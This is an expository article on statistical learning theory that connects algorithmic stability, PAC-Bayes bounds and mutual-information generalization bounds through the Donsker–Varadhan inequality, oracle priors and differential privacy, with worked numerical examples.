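# PAC-Bayes bounds, mutual information and algorithmic stability, and the Gaussian noise that links them

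## Training error, test error and three ways to bound the gap

A learning algorithm takes examples and returns a rule for handling new ones. Its users can measure how often the rule is wrong on the examples it was learned from, but they care about how often it will be wrong on new ones. Statistical learning theory studies the difference between these two error rates, and theorems that bound this difference are called generalization bounds.

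Many of these theorems rest on the idea that if an algorithm's output depends only a little on which particular examples it received, then the output cannot have fitted their peculiarities, and its error on them should be close to its error on new examples. The three approaches measure this dependence differently. Algorithmic stability measures how far the output moves when one training example is replaced. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") compare the distribution of the output with a reference distribution that does not depend on the data. Mutual information bounds use Claude Shannon's measure of how much one random quantity reveals about another, here the output and the training data. Stability is usually measured as a distance, while the other two approaches measure information. Adding Gaussian noise to the output is a standard way to turn a bound on the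 distance into a bound on the information.

### The gap, and a small example

Write S = (Z_1, ..., Z_n) for the *sample*: n independent draws from an unknown distribution. The algorithm returns a *hypothesis* W, usually a vector of weights, and if the algorithm is deterministic we can write W = A(S). A *loss function* ℓ(w, z) scores hypothesis w on example z. For classifiers the simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Three quantities follow:

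- population loss: F(w) = E ℓ(w, Z), where Z is a fresh example
- training loss: F_S(w) = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(w, Z_i)
- generalization gap: F(W) − F_S(W)

Anyone with the sample can compute the training loss. Nobody can compute the population loss, because the distribution is unknown.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a toy problem in which the gap can be large. The task is to learn a function on the integers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, from three observations: 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8, and 11 to 11. The line f(x) = x fits all three, and so does the cubic f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), which sends 0 to 9. Suppose the line is the truth and all 19 inputs are equally likely. The cubic then overfits. It has training loss 0 but is wrong on the other 16 inputs, so its population loss and its gap are both 16/19, about 0.84. If the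 cubic were the truth, the line would do just as badly, and we cannot tell from the three observations which one is the truth. A bound on the gap does not settle this either, because it guarantees only that training loss and population loss are close, and both may still be high.

The trouble comes from choosing W after looking at S. For a hypothesis w chosen beforehand, F_S(w) is an average of n independent terms with mean F(w), and Hoeffding's inequality, for losses in [0,1], gives

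F(w) ≤ F_S(w) + √(log(1/δ) / 2n) with probability at least 1 − δ.

At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the extra term is 0.039. If the algorithm picks from M hypotheses, the classical fix is to require the inequality to hold for all M at once, which replaces log(1/δ) with log(M/δ). *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2021) works through a case with 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, where a best training error of 0.26 yields a usable guarantee of 0.322 at 95% confidence. Its next case is a small neural network with 1,000,100 weights, each either +1 or −1, and 10,000 training images. Here M is 2 to the power 1,000,100, and the bound is far above 1, the largest possible error rate. This bound depends on how many hypotheses the algorithm could have returned, whereas the three approaches below take into account how it uses the data.

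### Stability and the replace-one identity

Call two samples *neighbouring* if they differ in one example. An algorithm has *loss stability* γ (the literature usually writes "uniform stability") if, for all neighbouring samples S and S' and every point z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S'), z)| ≤ γ.

It has *argument stability* β if the hypothesis itself moves by at most β, that is, ‖A(S) − A(S')‖ ≤ β in Euclidean or Hilbert norm. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the hypothesis, so that |ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w', z)| ≤ L‖w − w'‖ for every z, then setting w = A(S) and w' = A(S') gives γ ≤ Lβ. There is no such inequality in the other direction, because if the loss ignores one coordinate of w, that coordinate can change by any amount without changing any loss.

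The main example comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*. Their algorithm minimizes training loss plus a penalty α‖w‖², with a convex loss. They show that deleting one example moves the minimizer by at most L/(2αn). Replacing an example is a deletion followed by an insertion, so it costs at most twice as much: β ≤ L/(αn), and therefore γ ≤ L²/(αn). With L = 1, α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, both constants are at most 0.01. (Their definition of stability uses deletion throughout; the replacement form above is the one in Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*.)

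Loss stability is a worst-case condition, so it is not useful for deterministic classifiers under the 0-1 loss. Such a classifier's loss at a point is 0 or 1, so γ is also 0 or 1, and γ = 0 means that the algorithm returns the same classifier whatever the data. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem by using real-valued outputs and a loss that increases gradually from 0 to 1. Randomizing the algorithm and taking its expected 0-1 loss also works.

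Stability controls the gap because the expected gap is an average change in loss from replacing one training example. Let Z'_i be an extra example drawn from the same distribution, independently of S, and let S^i be S with Z_i replaced by Z'_i.

1. Z'_i is fresh for A(S), so E F(A(S)) = E ℓ(A(S), Z'_i).
2. Z_i and Z'_i are exchangeable, so we may swap their names: E ℓ(A(S), Z_i) = E ℓ(A(S^i), Z'_i).
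3. Subtract, and average over i:

E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σ_i E[ℓ(A(S), Z'_i) − ℓ(A(S^i), Z'_i)].

Each term on the right compares the loss at one point for two hypotheses, one learned from a sample without the point and one from a sample with it. The samples are neighbours, so each term is at most γ in absolute value, and the expected gap is therefore at most γ, which is at most Lβ. The identity is exact, so only these bounds can be loose. The extreme case is an algorithm that stores its sample as a lookup table and answers wrongly everywhere else. If examples never repeat, every term is 1 − 0 = 1, so the expected gap is also 1. The same proof works for a randomized algorithm if the expectations also average over its random choices.

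### Three information quantities

The other two approaches need a way to compare probability distributions. The *KL divergence* of Q from P is the expected log ratio of their densities under Q:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q log(q/p).

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) is never negative, and it is zero only when Q = P. All logarithms here are natural, so the unit is the nat. If Q is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and P is a fair coin, then KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 ≈ 0.37. KL(P‖Q) is about 0.51, so KL divergence is not symmetric and is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

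The *mutual information* I(W;S) between the output W and the sample S is the average over samples of the KL divergence between the output's distribution given the sample and its distribution averaged over samples. For example, an algorithm might read one bit of the sample, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and output only that bit, with a 10% chance of getting it wrong. Given the sample, the output takes one value with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but averaged over samples both values are equally likely. The KL divergence between these distributions is about 0.37 nats for every sample, so I(W;S) is also about 0.37 nats. If the algorithm always reported the bit correctly, I(W;S) would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

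Both quantities are often infinite for ordinary algorithms. KL(Q‖P) is infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to a set that has probability zero under P. A deterministic algorithm with real-valued weights puts all its probability on a single point, which has probability zero under any smooth P. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalization Bounds* that a bound based on I(W;S) is also vacuous when the hypothesis is a deterministic function of the data and both are continuous. An algorithm can therefore be extremely stable and still have infinite mutual information with its sample. One remedy is to add noise to the output, and another is to use conditional mutual information, which measures only how well the output reveals which example of each of n known pairs was in the training sample.

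The last definition concerns the loss. A random variable U is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter R if

log E exp(t(U − E U)) ≤ t²R²/2 for every real t.

A Gaussian with standard deviation R meets this condition with equality, so the condition amounts to having tails no heavier than that Gaussian's. Xu and Raginsky (2017) recall in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* that any loss with values in [a, b] satisfies the condition with R = (b − a)/2, which gives R = 1/2 for a loss in [0,1]. Averaging n independent losses divides R by √n, so with 100 examples the training loss of a hypothesis chosen before seeing the data has parameter 0.05.

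### Three kinds of guarantee

W and S are both random, and a theorem may average over either, so two bounds on the gap can guarantee different things. Hellström and colleagues distinguish three forms, and Alquier proves a single bound in all three. They appear below for losses in [0,1]. P is the *prior*, a distribution over hypotheses that does not depend on the sample. Q is the *posterior*, the distribution from which the algorithm draws W given the sample. The user fixes the number λ > 0 in advance.

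| Guarantee | What is random | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| On average | Expectation over S and W | E F(W) ≤ E F_S(W) + λ/(8n) + E KL(Q‖P)/λ |
| PAC-Bayes | Probability 1 − δ over S, average over W | E_Q F(W) ≤ E_Q F_S(W) + λ/(8n) + [KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)]/λ |
| Single draw | Probability 1 − δ over S and W together | F(W) ≤ F_S(W) + λ/(8n) + [log(q(W)/p(W)) + log(1/δ)]/λ |

The average form is the easiest to prove and the weakest in practice. An algorithm with a gap of 0.9 on one sample in a hundred and no gap on the rest has an expected gap of only 0.009, even though anyone holding one of the bad samples faces a gap of 0.9. Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel in the average. Because the gap can be negative, Markov's inequality does not turn the bound E[gap] ≤ γ into a high-probability bound, as Feldman and Vondrak note. Stable algorithms do have high-probability bounds, but those need separate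 proofs. A high-probability bound easily gives an average one, since a loss in [0,1] whose gap is at most ε with probability 1 − δ has an expected gap of at most ε + δ.

The PAC-Bayes form applies to the sample actually in hand, but it covers a randomized predictor, which draws a new W for each use, and only on average over those draws. It holds for every Q simultaneously, so a user can use the data to choose the posterior that minimizes the right-hand side and still keep the guarantee. The single-draw form gives up that freedom because its probability runs over draws from one particular Q. It is closest to practice, where someone trains a network once and deploys that network. Its bound contains the log ratio at the drawn W, which is random, instead of the average of that ratio, the KL divergence.

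For a deterministic algorithm, Q puts all its probability on one point, so the PAC-Bayes and single-draw bounds coincide. With a continuous prior, both bounds are infinite for the reason above.

### Where the three lines began

Stability is the oldest of the three approaches. Rogers, Wagner and Devroye used it in the 1970s to analyse nearest-neighbour classifiers, whose hypothesis class is too rich for arguments that count hypotheses. Bousquet and Elisseeff's 2002 paper introduced uniform stability and applied it to support vector machines and regularized regression. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extended the theory to algorithms that make random choices.

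PAC-Bayes began with Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997) and McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998). *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) later described the aim as letting a prior carry domain knowledge, as in Bayesian statistics, with a guarantee that holds whether or not the prior is true. In the simplest case, a countable list of hypotheses, the bound replaces log M with log(1/P(w)), so it is tighter for hypotheses with higher prior probability. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) replaced that term with KL(Q‖P), which extended the bound to continuous classes.

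Mutual information bounds came out of a different problem, the bias that arises when analysts compute many statistics and report the most striking one. Russo and Zou (2015) studied this in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, with examples such as a researcher who tests 2,000 genes against weight loss and publishes the strongest correlation. They bounded the bias by R√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the choice of statistic and the values of all of them. If the 2,000 statistics were independent Gaussian noise and the researcher picked the largest, I would be log 2,000 ≈ 7.6 nats and the bound would be 3.9 standard deviations, which is close to the true bias. Xu and Raginsky extended the argument to learning algorithms with uncountably many hypotheses, where it bounds the expected gap by √(2R² I(W;S)/n).

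They also described a small I(W;S) as a kind of stability, which links mutual information bounds, the newest of the three approaches, to the oldest. Alquier more bluntly calls mutual information bounds a rediscovery of a PAC-Bayes technique that Olivier Catoni published in the 2000s and the field missed.

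## How PAC-Bayes and mutual information bounds come from one inequality

Alquier's charge of rediscovery is easy to check, because the two kinds of bound have almost the same proof. W depends on the sample, which makes the gap hard to analyse directly, so both proofs first switch to a simpler distribution in which W and the sample are independent. This step uses an inequality that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1975, and it adds a KL divergence to the bound. Both proofs then apply an ordinary concentration inequality, of the kind that works for a hypothesis chosen in advance.

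### The Donsker–Varadhan inequality

Let P and Q be distributions on the same space, and let f be any function for which E_P exp(f) is finite. Then

E_Q f ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P exp(f).

The function f can be read as a measure of overfitting. If f is rarely large under P, the last term is small, so the average of f under Q can be large only if Q is far from P in KL divergence.

The proof takes two lines. Reweight P in proportion to exp(f) to get a new distribution G, known as the *Gibbs distribution*, with density g = p exp(f) / E_P exp(f). Taking logarithms and averaging under Q gives

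KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q f + log E_P exp(f).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the inequality follows, with equality exactly when Q = G.

The inequality can hold with equality, as the biased coin from the previous section shows. P is a fair coin, Q lands heads 90% of the time, and KL(Q‖P) ≈ 0.37. Let f be log 9 ≈ 2.2 on heads and 0 on tails. The left side is 0.9 × log 9 ≈ 1.98, and the right side is 0.37 + log 5 ≈ 1.98. The two sides are equal because weighting P by e^f, which is 9 on heads and 1 on tails, and normalizing gives Q.

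### The mutual information bound

The Xu–Raginsky bound comes from applying the inequality to the pair (W, S). Q is the true joint distribution, in which the algorithm computes W from S. Under P, W has the same marginal distribution as under Q, but S is a fresh sample independent of W. The KL divergence between Q and P is I(W;S). The function f is λ times the generalization gap, with λ > 0.

1. Donsker–Varadhan gives λ E[F(W) − F_S(W)] ≤ I(W;S) + log E_P exp(λ(F(W) − F_S(W))).
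2. Under P the hypothesis is independent of the sample, so F_S(w) is an average of n independent losses and has sub-Gaussian parameter R/√n. The last term is therefore at most λ²R²/(2n).
3. Dividing by λ gives E[F(W) − F_S(W)] ≤ I(W;S)/λ + λR²/(2n).
4. The choice λ = √(2n I(W;S))/R makes the two terms equal and their sum as small as possible.

Repeating the steps with a negative λ bounds the gap from the other side, and together they give

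|E[F(W) − F_S(W)]| ≤ √(2R² I(W;S)/n).

For a loss in [0,1], R is 1/2. With n = 1,000 and I(W;S) = 2 nats, the bound is √0.001, or about 0.032. The bound shrinks as n grows only if I(W;S) grows more slowly than n.

Xu and Raginsky point out that an algorithm choosing among k hypotheses has I(W;S) ≤ log k, however it uses the data. For Alquier's example of 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, this bounds the expected gap by 0.048. The classical counting argument gave 0.062 for the same problem, but that bound holds with 95% confidence, while 0.048 bounds only the average gap. If I(W;S) is less than log 100 nats, the mutual information bound is smaller still, an improvement not available from the counting argument.

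### The PAC-Bayes bound

For PAC-Bayes, hold the sample fixed and apply the inequality to W alone, with P as the prior and Q as any posterior. The function f can again be λ times the gap, and this leads to the PAC-Bayes row of the table in the previous section. A different f gives a sharper result. Write

kl(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

for the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p, and let f(w) = n kl(F_S(w)‖F(w)). Take the 0-1 loss first.

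1. For every Q, n E_Q kl(F_S(W)‖F(W)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log X, where X = E_P exp(n kl(F_S(W)‖F(W))). X depends on the sample but not on Q.
2. Averaged over samples, X is at most n + 1. The prior does not depend on the sample, so we can fix w and average over samples first. If w has true error rate p, it makes k mistakes on the sample with probability C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the binomial coefficient. For that k, the exponential equals (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k) divided by p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). The unknown p cancels from the product, leaving C(n,k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k). This is the probability of k heads in n tosses of a coin with bias k/n, so it is at most 1, and k takes n + 1 values.
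3. By Markov's inequality, X ≤ (n + 1)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. The function kl is convex, so moving the average over Q inside it can only reduce the left side.

The result is the Langford–Seeger bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, for all Q at once,

kl(E_Q F_S(W)‖E_Q F(W)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + log((n + 1)/δ)]/n.

Published versions differ mainly in the logarithmic term. Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proved the moment inequality for every loss in [0,1] and replaced n + 1 with 2√n, which roughly halves the log n term. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) credits Germain and colleagues with first stating the general form that covers these versions.

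The bound limits the population loss only implicitly. To use it, one searches numerically for the largest loss that satisfies the inequality. Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)², gives an explicit but looser version, which is McAllester's square-root form:

E_Q F(W) ≤ E_Q F_S(W) + √([KL(Q‖P) + log((n + 1)/δ)]/(2n)).

With n = 1,000, KL(Q‖P) = 2 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.077, more than twice the 0.032 found above. The whole difference comes from the logarithm that the high-confidence guarantee adds. The logarithm is 9.9 here, while the KL divergence is 2.

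The square-root form is also loose when the training loss is small, because Pinsker's inequality loses the 1/n rate of the Langford–Seeger bound. If the training loss is zero, for example, then kl(0‖p) = −log(1 − p), and the Langford–Seeger bound limits the population loss to 0.012, a sixth of the limit from the square-root form.

*More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) shows how other choices of f produce other known bounds. Catoni's choice is f = −n log(1 − (1 − e^(−λ/n)) F(w)) − λF_S(w), whose exponential average is at most 1. This removes the log n term, but the user must fix λ before seeing the data. Hellström and colleagues use Catoni's bound to derive a simpler one due to McAllester, one case of which is E_Q F(W) ≤ 2 E_Q F_S(W) + 2[KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)]/n. In the example with zero training loss, this gives 0.010, slightly better than Langford–Seeger. With a training loss of 0.2, the bound would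 be at least 0.4.

### The best prior

The KL divergence in the PAC-Bayes bound depends on the prior, while I(W;S) involves no prior at all. A short identity connects them. Let Q_S be the algorithm's output distribution given the sample, and let P_W be that distribution averaged over samples. For any prior P,

E KL(Q_S‖P) = I(W;S) + KL(P_W‖P).

To prove it, split the log ratio inside the KL divergence:

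log(q_S/p) = log(q_S/p_W) + log(p_W/p).

The average of log(q_S/p_W) over S and W is I(W;S) by definition. The other term, log(p_W/p), depends only on W, whose marginal distribution is P_W, so its average is KL(P_W‖P).

KL(P_W‖P) is never negative and is zero only when P = P_W, so the average output distribution P_W is the prior that minimizes the expected KL divergence, which is the expected PAC-Bayes complexity. The minimum is the mutual information. Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, call the identity the golden formula and P_W the oracle prior. Feldman and Steinke (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describe P_W as the centre of the family of output distributions.

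The algorithm that reports one bit of its sample, with a 10% chance of error, has mutual information of 0.37 nats, and its P_W is a fair coin. Suppose the prior P instead puts 80% on the value 1. When the sample's bit is 1, the KL divergence is only 0.04, compared with 0.37 under the oracle prior P_W. When the bit is 0, the divergence is 1.15. The average is 0.59, which equals 0.37 + KL(P_W‖P) = 0.37 + 0.22. So the oracle prior is best on average, but another prior can give a smaller divergence on a particular sample.

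The identity implies that I(W;S) ≤ E KL(Q_S‖P) for every prior P, so any convenient prior gives an upper bound on the mutual information. Later sections use this bound with Gaussian priors. If I(W;S) is infinite, the expected KL divergence is also infinite for every prior.

### Priors that depend on the unknown distribution

In practice nobody knows P_W, because computing it would mean running the algorithm on many samples from the data distribution, and the user has only one. The PAC-Bayes theorem still allows P_W as the prior. Dziugaite and Roy (2018) note in *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* that the prior may depend on the data distribution as long as it does not depend on the sample. The bound therefore holds, but its KL term is unknown. For some algorithms we can bound that term without computing the prior.

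Catoni took this route in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007). His prior has a density proportional to exp(−βF(w)) relative to a reference distribution, for a constant β > 0, so it favours hypotheses with low population loss. He compared posteriors with this unobservable prior and then removed it from most of the resulting bound.

Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2013) obtained an especially clean result for *Gibbs posteriors*, whose density is proportional to exp(−τF_S(w)). They matched this posterior Q with the prior P proportional to exp(−τF(w)), using the same reference distribution and the same τ. Adding KL(P‖Q), which is not negative, to KL(Q‖P) cancels the normalizing constants:

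KL(Q‖P) ≤ τ(E_Q[F − F_S] − E_P[F − F_S]).

Both terms on the right are generalization gaps, and *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) explains that any PAC-Bayes bound with prior P can control them. Write B = log((n + 1)/δ). The square-root bound holds in both directions, so the gap under Q is at most √((KL(Q‖P) + B)/(2n)), and the gap under P is at most √(B/(2n)) in size. Substituting these leaves an inequality with KL(Q‖P) on both sides, and solving it gives

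KL(Q‖P) ≤ τ√(2B/n) + τ²/(2n).

The right-hand side does not depend on the sample, the number of weights or the reference distribution. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and τ = √n ≈ 32, the KL divergence is at most 4.95, and the square-root bound on the gap is 0.086. With τ = 1,000, the limit on the KL divergence rises to about 640 and the bound on the gap to 0.57, which is nearly useless. Concentrating the posterior on hypotheses that fit the sample well requires a large τ, so the method works best for algorithms that do not fit the sample closely.

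A cruder way to get a good prior is to choose it using part of the sample. The bound then uses the training loss on only the remaining m examples, though the posterior can still depend on all n. As Hellström and colleagues explain, this may greatly reduce the KL term, but the bound divides by m instead of n.

### Average or high probability, and who can compute what

Because I(W;S) is an average over all samples, it gives only weak guarantees at high confidence. Xu and Raginsky do prove a high-probability version, in which the gap stays within α with probability 1 − δ once

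n ≥ (8R²/α²)(I(W;S)/δ + log(2/δ)).

This formula divides the information by δ, whereas in PAC-Bayes bounds δ appears only inside a logarithm. For a loss in [0,1], I(W;S) = 2, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 8,700 examples. The square-root PAC-Bayes bound requires about 570 if the KL divergence on the observed sample is 2, but it covers only the average over draws from Q. Xu and Raginsky also bound the expected absolute gap, in which positive and negative gaps can't cancel, by √(2R²(I(W;S) + log 2)/n). In the running example, this raises the bound only from 0.032 to 0.037.

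A PAC-Bayes bound covers every posterior at once because, in step 1 above, Q appears only in the KL divergence and not in X. The posterior that minimizes E_Q F_S(W) + KL(Q‖P)/λ is the Gibbs posterior, which has density proportional to p(w) exp(−λF_S(w)) and attains equality in Donsker–Varadhan. Xu and Raginsky derive the same algorithm from mutual information. They start with expected training loss plus I(W;S)/λ, but minimizing this requires knowing the data distribution, so they replace I(W;S) with its upper bound E KL(Q_S‖P). The Gibbs posterior minimizes the resulting objective.

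In the average bound, we can choose the best λ without loosening the bound, as in step 4 of its proof, because I(W;S) is a constant. In a high-probability bound, the KL divergence varies with the sample, so the best λ does too, but the guarantee holds only for a λ fixed beforehand. The usual fix is to prove the bound for a grid of values and split the allowed failure probability among them, which loosens the bound slightly. Banerjee and Montúfar list two published bounds that are wrong because they optimize λ without such a correction.

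PAC-Bayes bounds are also easier to compute. Once the user has chosen a prior, the right-hand side depends only on the sample, the prior and the posterior. I(W;S) depends on the unknown data distribution, so we must first bound it using a property of the algorithm, such as its stability.

### The missed connection and the unified accounts

Feldman and Steinke derived their own guarantees from mutual information and called the approach closely related to PAC-Bayes. They wrote that Russo and Zou, as well as Xu and Raginsky, "appear to have overlooked the direct connection" between the two. They also noted that McAllester's 2013 overview used the average output distribution as the prior without observing that the expected KL divergence then equals mutual information. The criticism is a little harsh on Russo and Zou, who, according to Hellström and colleagues, did notice the resemblance and suggested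 exploring it.

Later work made the connection systematic. Banerjee and Montúfar start from an inequality that Tong Zhang published in 2006. For sub-Gaussian losses it implies that the quantity

V = λ E_Q[F(W) − F_S(W)] − KL(Q_S‖P) − λ²R²/(2n)

satisfies E exp(V) ≤ 1 over samples. Jensen's inequality turns this into E V ≤ 0, which is the mutual information bound once we set P = P_W and optimize λ. Markov's inequality turns it into V ≤ log(1/δ) with probability 1 − δ, which is a PAC-Bayes bound. The same inequality also covers some losses with heavier tails than a Gaussian.

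*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) uses a similar exponential inequality, and the average version is called MAC-Bayes, for "mean approximately correct". The paper also addresses a problem that no ordinary prior can solve. Livni and Moran (2020) had found a class of classifiers that is learnable in the classical sense, but for which every algorithm has some data distribution where either the KL divergence is arbitrarily large or the population loss exceeds 1/4. This holds even if the prior depends on the data distribution. Grünwald and colleagues let the prior depend on n pairs of examples, but not on which member of each pair was in the training sample. With the best prior of this kind, the expected KL divergence equals the conditional mutual information, just as it equals ordinary mutual information with the prior P_W. For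 some losses, including bounded squared error, they also show that if the algorithm minimizes training loss, its expected gap shrinks like the conditional mutual information divided by n, without the square root.

Hellström and colleagues treat the two steps of the proof as replaceable. For example, replacing Donsker–Varadhan with Hölder's inequality allows losses with heavy tails, but the resulting bound grows like a power of 1/δ.

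### What the 2026 papers add

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure*, bound the probability of a bad event directly. They use the data processing inequality, by which passing two distributions through the same operation cannot increase the divergence between them. Here the operation checks whether the event occurs, for example whether the gap is at least α in absolute value. Let p be the event's true probability, and let q be its probability if W were independent of S. Then kl(p‖q) ≤ I(W;S), and Hoeffding's inequality gives q ≤ 2 exp(−2nα²) for losses in [0,1]. With I(W;S) = 2 and α = 0.1, about 2,200 examples are enough to guarantee p ≤ 0.05, instead of the 8,700 above.

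For KL divergence, though, their inequality only matches the best earlier one. It improves on earlier results for other divergences, such as the squared Hellinger distance and the power divergences, and gives a tighter PAC-Bayes bound for the power divergences. Liu and colleagues say that it is not yet clear which of their bounds to prefer in practice. High confidence also still requires a large sample, since the required size grows like I(W;S)/δ for small δ.

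Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, attack infinite KL divergence. They divide the sample into blocks S_1, ..., S_J of equal size and apply Donsker–Varadhan to each block separately. For sub-Gaussian losses they get

E[F(W) − F_S(W)] ≤ √((2R²/n) Σ_j E KL(P_{W|S_j}‖P)),

where P_{W|S_j} is the distribution of the output given block j alone, averaged over the other blocks. If P is the oracle prior, the identity above turns the sum into Σ_j I(W;S_j), which is never more than I(W;S) because the blocks are independent. Blocks of one example give the single-example bounds of the next section.

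Their example estimates the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, using the sample average as W and a squared loss capped at 1. W is a deterministic function of the sample, so the ordinary bound is infinite for every prior. But given one block of m examples, W is still random because it depends on the other n − m examples, and the expected KL divergence per block is m/(2(n − m)). The formula then bounds the gap by 1/(2√(n − m)). For n = 1,000, this is 0.016 with m = 1 and 0.022 with m = 500, so the block size hardly matters in this example as long as there are at least two blocks.

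The improvement applies only on average. Frey and colleagues construct a learning problem in which the algorithm overfits dramatically on a few samples and has zero loss on the rest. Their average bound vanishes like 1/√n, but no bound that depends on δ only through log(1/δ) can hold with high probability and shrink appreciably faster than 1/log n. This is because the proof averages over the other blocks before it applies Donsker–Varadhan, and this step loses the information about whether the observed sample is one on which the algorithm overfits. The block terms also depend on the unknown data distribution, as mutual information does, so anyone applying the bound must first control them using what they know about the data and the algorithm.

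## Mutual information as a measure of distributional stability

Stability of an algorithm's output distribution is one property that can supply this control. The forms of stability used so far, loss stability and argument stability, compare single hypotheses, which is not enough to keep I(W;S) finite. For a randomized algorithm, we can instead use a divergence such as KL to measure how much Q_S, the distribution from which the algorithm draws W, changes when one training example is replaced. If every such change is at most ε in KL divergence and the examples are independent, then I(W;S) is at most εn.

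### Five definitions

The strictest definition comes from research on data privacy, where the aim is to publish statistics about a group of people without revealing much about any one of them. An algorithm is *ε-differentially private* if, for all neighbouring samples S and S' and every set E of hypotheses,

Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(S') ∈ E].

If Q_S has density q_S, ε-differential privacy means that log(q_S(w)/q_{S'}(w)) stays between −ε and ε for every w. The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio, and differential privacy limits its maximum, so *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) calls the property max-KL stability. A weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, requires only that Q_S(A) ≤ e^ε Q_{S'}(A) + δ for every event A, where δ is a small probability. The two versions are usually called "pure" and "approximate" differential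 privacy.

The other four definitions are milder. Write Z_{−i} for the sample without its i-th example.

- *KL stability*: KL(Q_S‖Q_{S'}) ≤ ε for all neighbouring S and S'.
- *Total variation (TV) stability*: |Q_S(E) − Q_{S'}(E)| ≤ ε for all neighbouring S and S' and every set E.
- *Average leave-one-out KL stability*: (1/n) Σ_i KL(Q_S‖M_i) ≤ ε for every S, where M_i is some distribution that depends on Z_{−i} but not on Z_i.
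- *Mutual information stability*: (1/n) Σ_i I(W;Z_i|Z_{−i}) ≤ ε for every distribution of S, even one with dependent examples.

The quantity I(W;Z_i|Z_{−i}) is the information W gives about Z_i to someone who already knows all the other examples. It differs from the CMI of the first section, which conditions on n pairs of examples. Feldman and Steinke introduced the leave-one-out definition and adapted the last definition from Raginsky, Rakhlin, Tsao, Wu and Xu, who had considered only independent examples.

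These constants can differ greatly for the same algorithm. Suppose the earlier algorithm, which reports one bit with a 10% chance of error, reports the first example, Z_1. Flipping Z_1 changes the probability of a given output from 0.9 to 0.1, so the algorithm is differentially private only with ε = log 9 ≈ 2.2, its KL constant is 1.76 and its TV constant is 0.8. Changing any other example has no effect, and only the two averaged definitions reflect this. With a fair coin as M_1, the divergence is 0.37 for the first example and zero for the rest, so both averaged constants are 0.37/n.

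Feldman and Steinke point out that this averaging makes their definition poor for privacy, since an algorithm can satisfy it while exposing one person's data and protecting everyone else's. The exposure does little harm to generalization, because one example has only a small effect on the average training loss.

### From differential privacy to mutual information

*Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) collects the implications between definitions of stability, most of which Feldman and Steinke had proved. An algorithm that is √(2ε)-differentially private satisfies the KL, leave-one-out and mutual information definitions with constant ε, and when the examples are independent, I(W;S) ≤ εn.

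1. *Differential privacy gives KL stability.* Draw W from Q_S and let L = log(q_S(W)/q_{S'}(W)). The mean of L is KL(Q_S‖Q_{S'}), and E exp(−L) = 1, because averaging q_{S'}/q_S under Q_S gives the total probability under Q_{S'}. L lies between −√(2ε) and √(2ε), so it is sub-Gaussian with parameter √(2ε). The sub-Gaussian condition with t = −1 then gives 0 = log E exp(−L) ≤ −KL(Q_S‖Q_{S'}) + ε.
2. *KL stability gives leave-one-out stability.* Let M_i be the algorithm's output distribution when some fixed example takes the place of Z_i. The two samples are neighbours, so KL(Q_S‖M_i) ≤ ε for every i.
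3. *Leave-one-out stability gives mutual information stability.* Hold Z_{−i} fixed. Then I(W;Z_i|Z_{−i}) is the expected KL divergence of Q_S from its own average over Z_i. The previous section showed that this average is the best possible reference distribution, so using M_i in its place can only increase the expected divergence. Averaging over i gives the result.
4. *Mutual information stability bounds I(W;S).* By the chain rule, I(W;S) = Σ_i I(W;Z_i|Z_1, ..., Z_{i−1}). If the examples are independent, the i-th term equals the information that W and the earlier examples jointly carry about Z_i, because the earlier examples alone carry none. Likewise, I(W;Z_i|Z_{−i}) equals the information that W and all the other examples jointly carry about Z_i. Adding variables cannot reduce information, so each term is at most I(W;Z_i|Z_{−i}), and the sum is at most εn.

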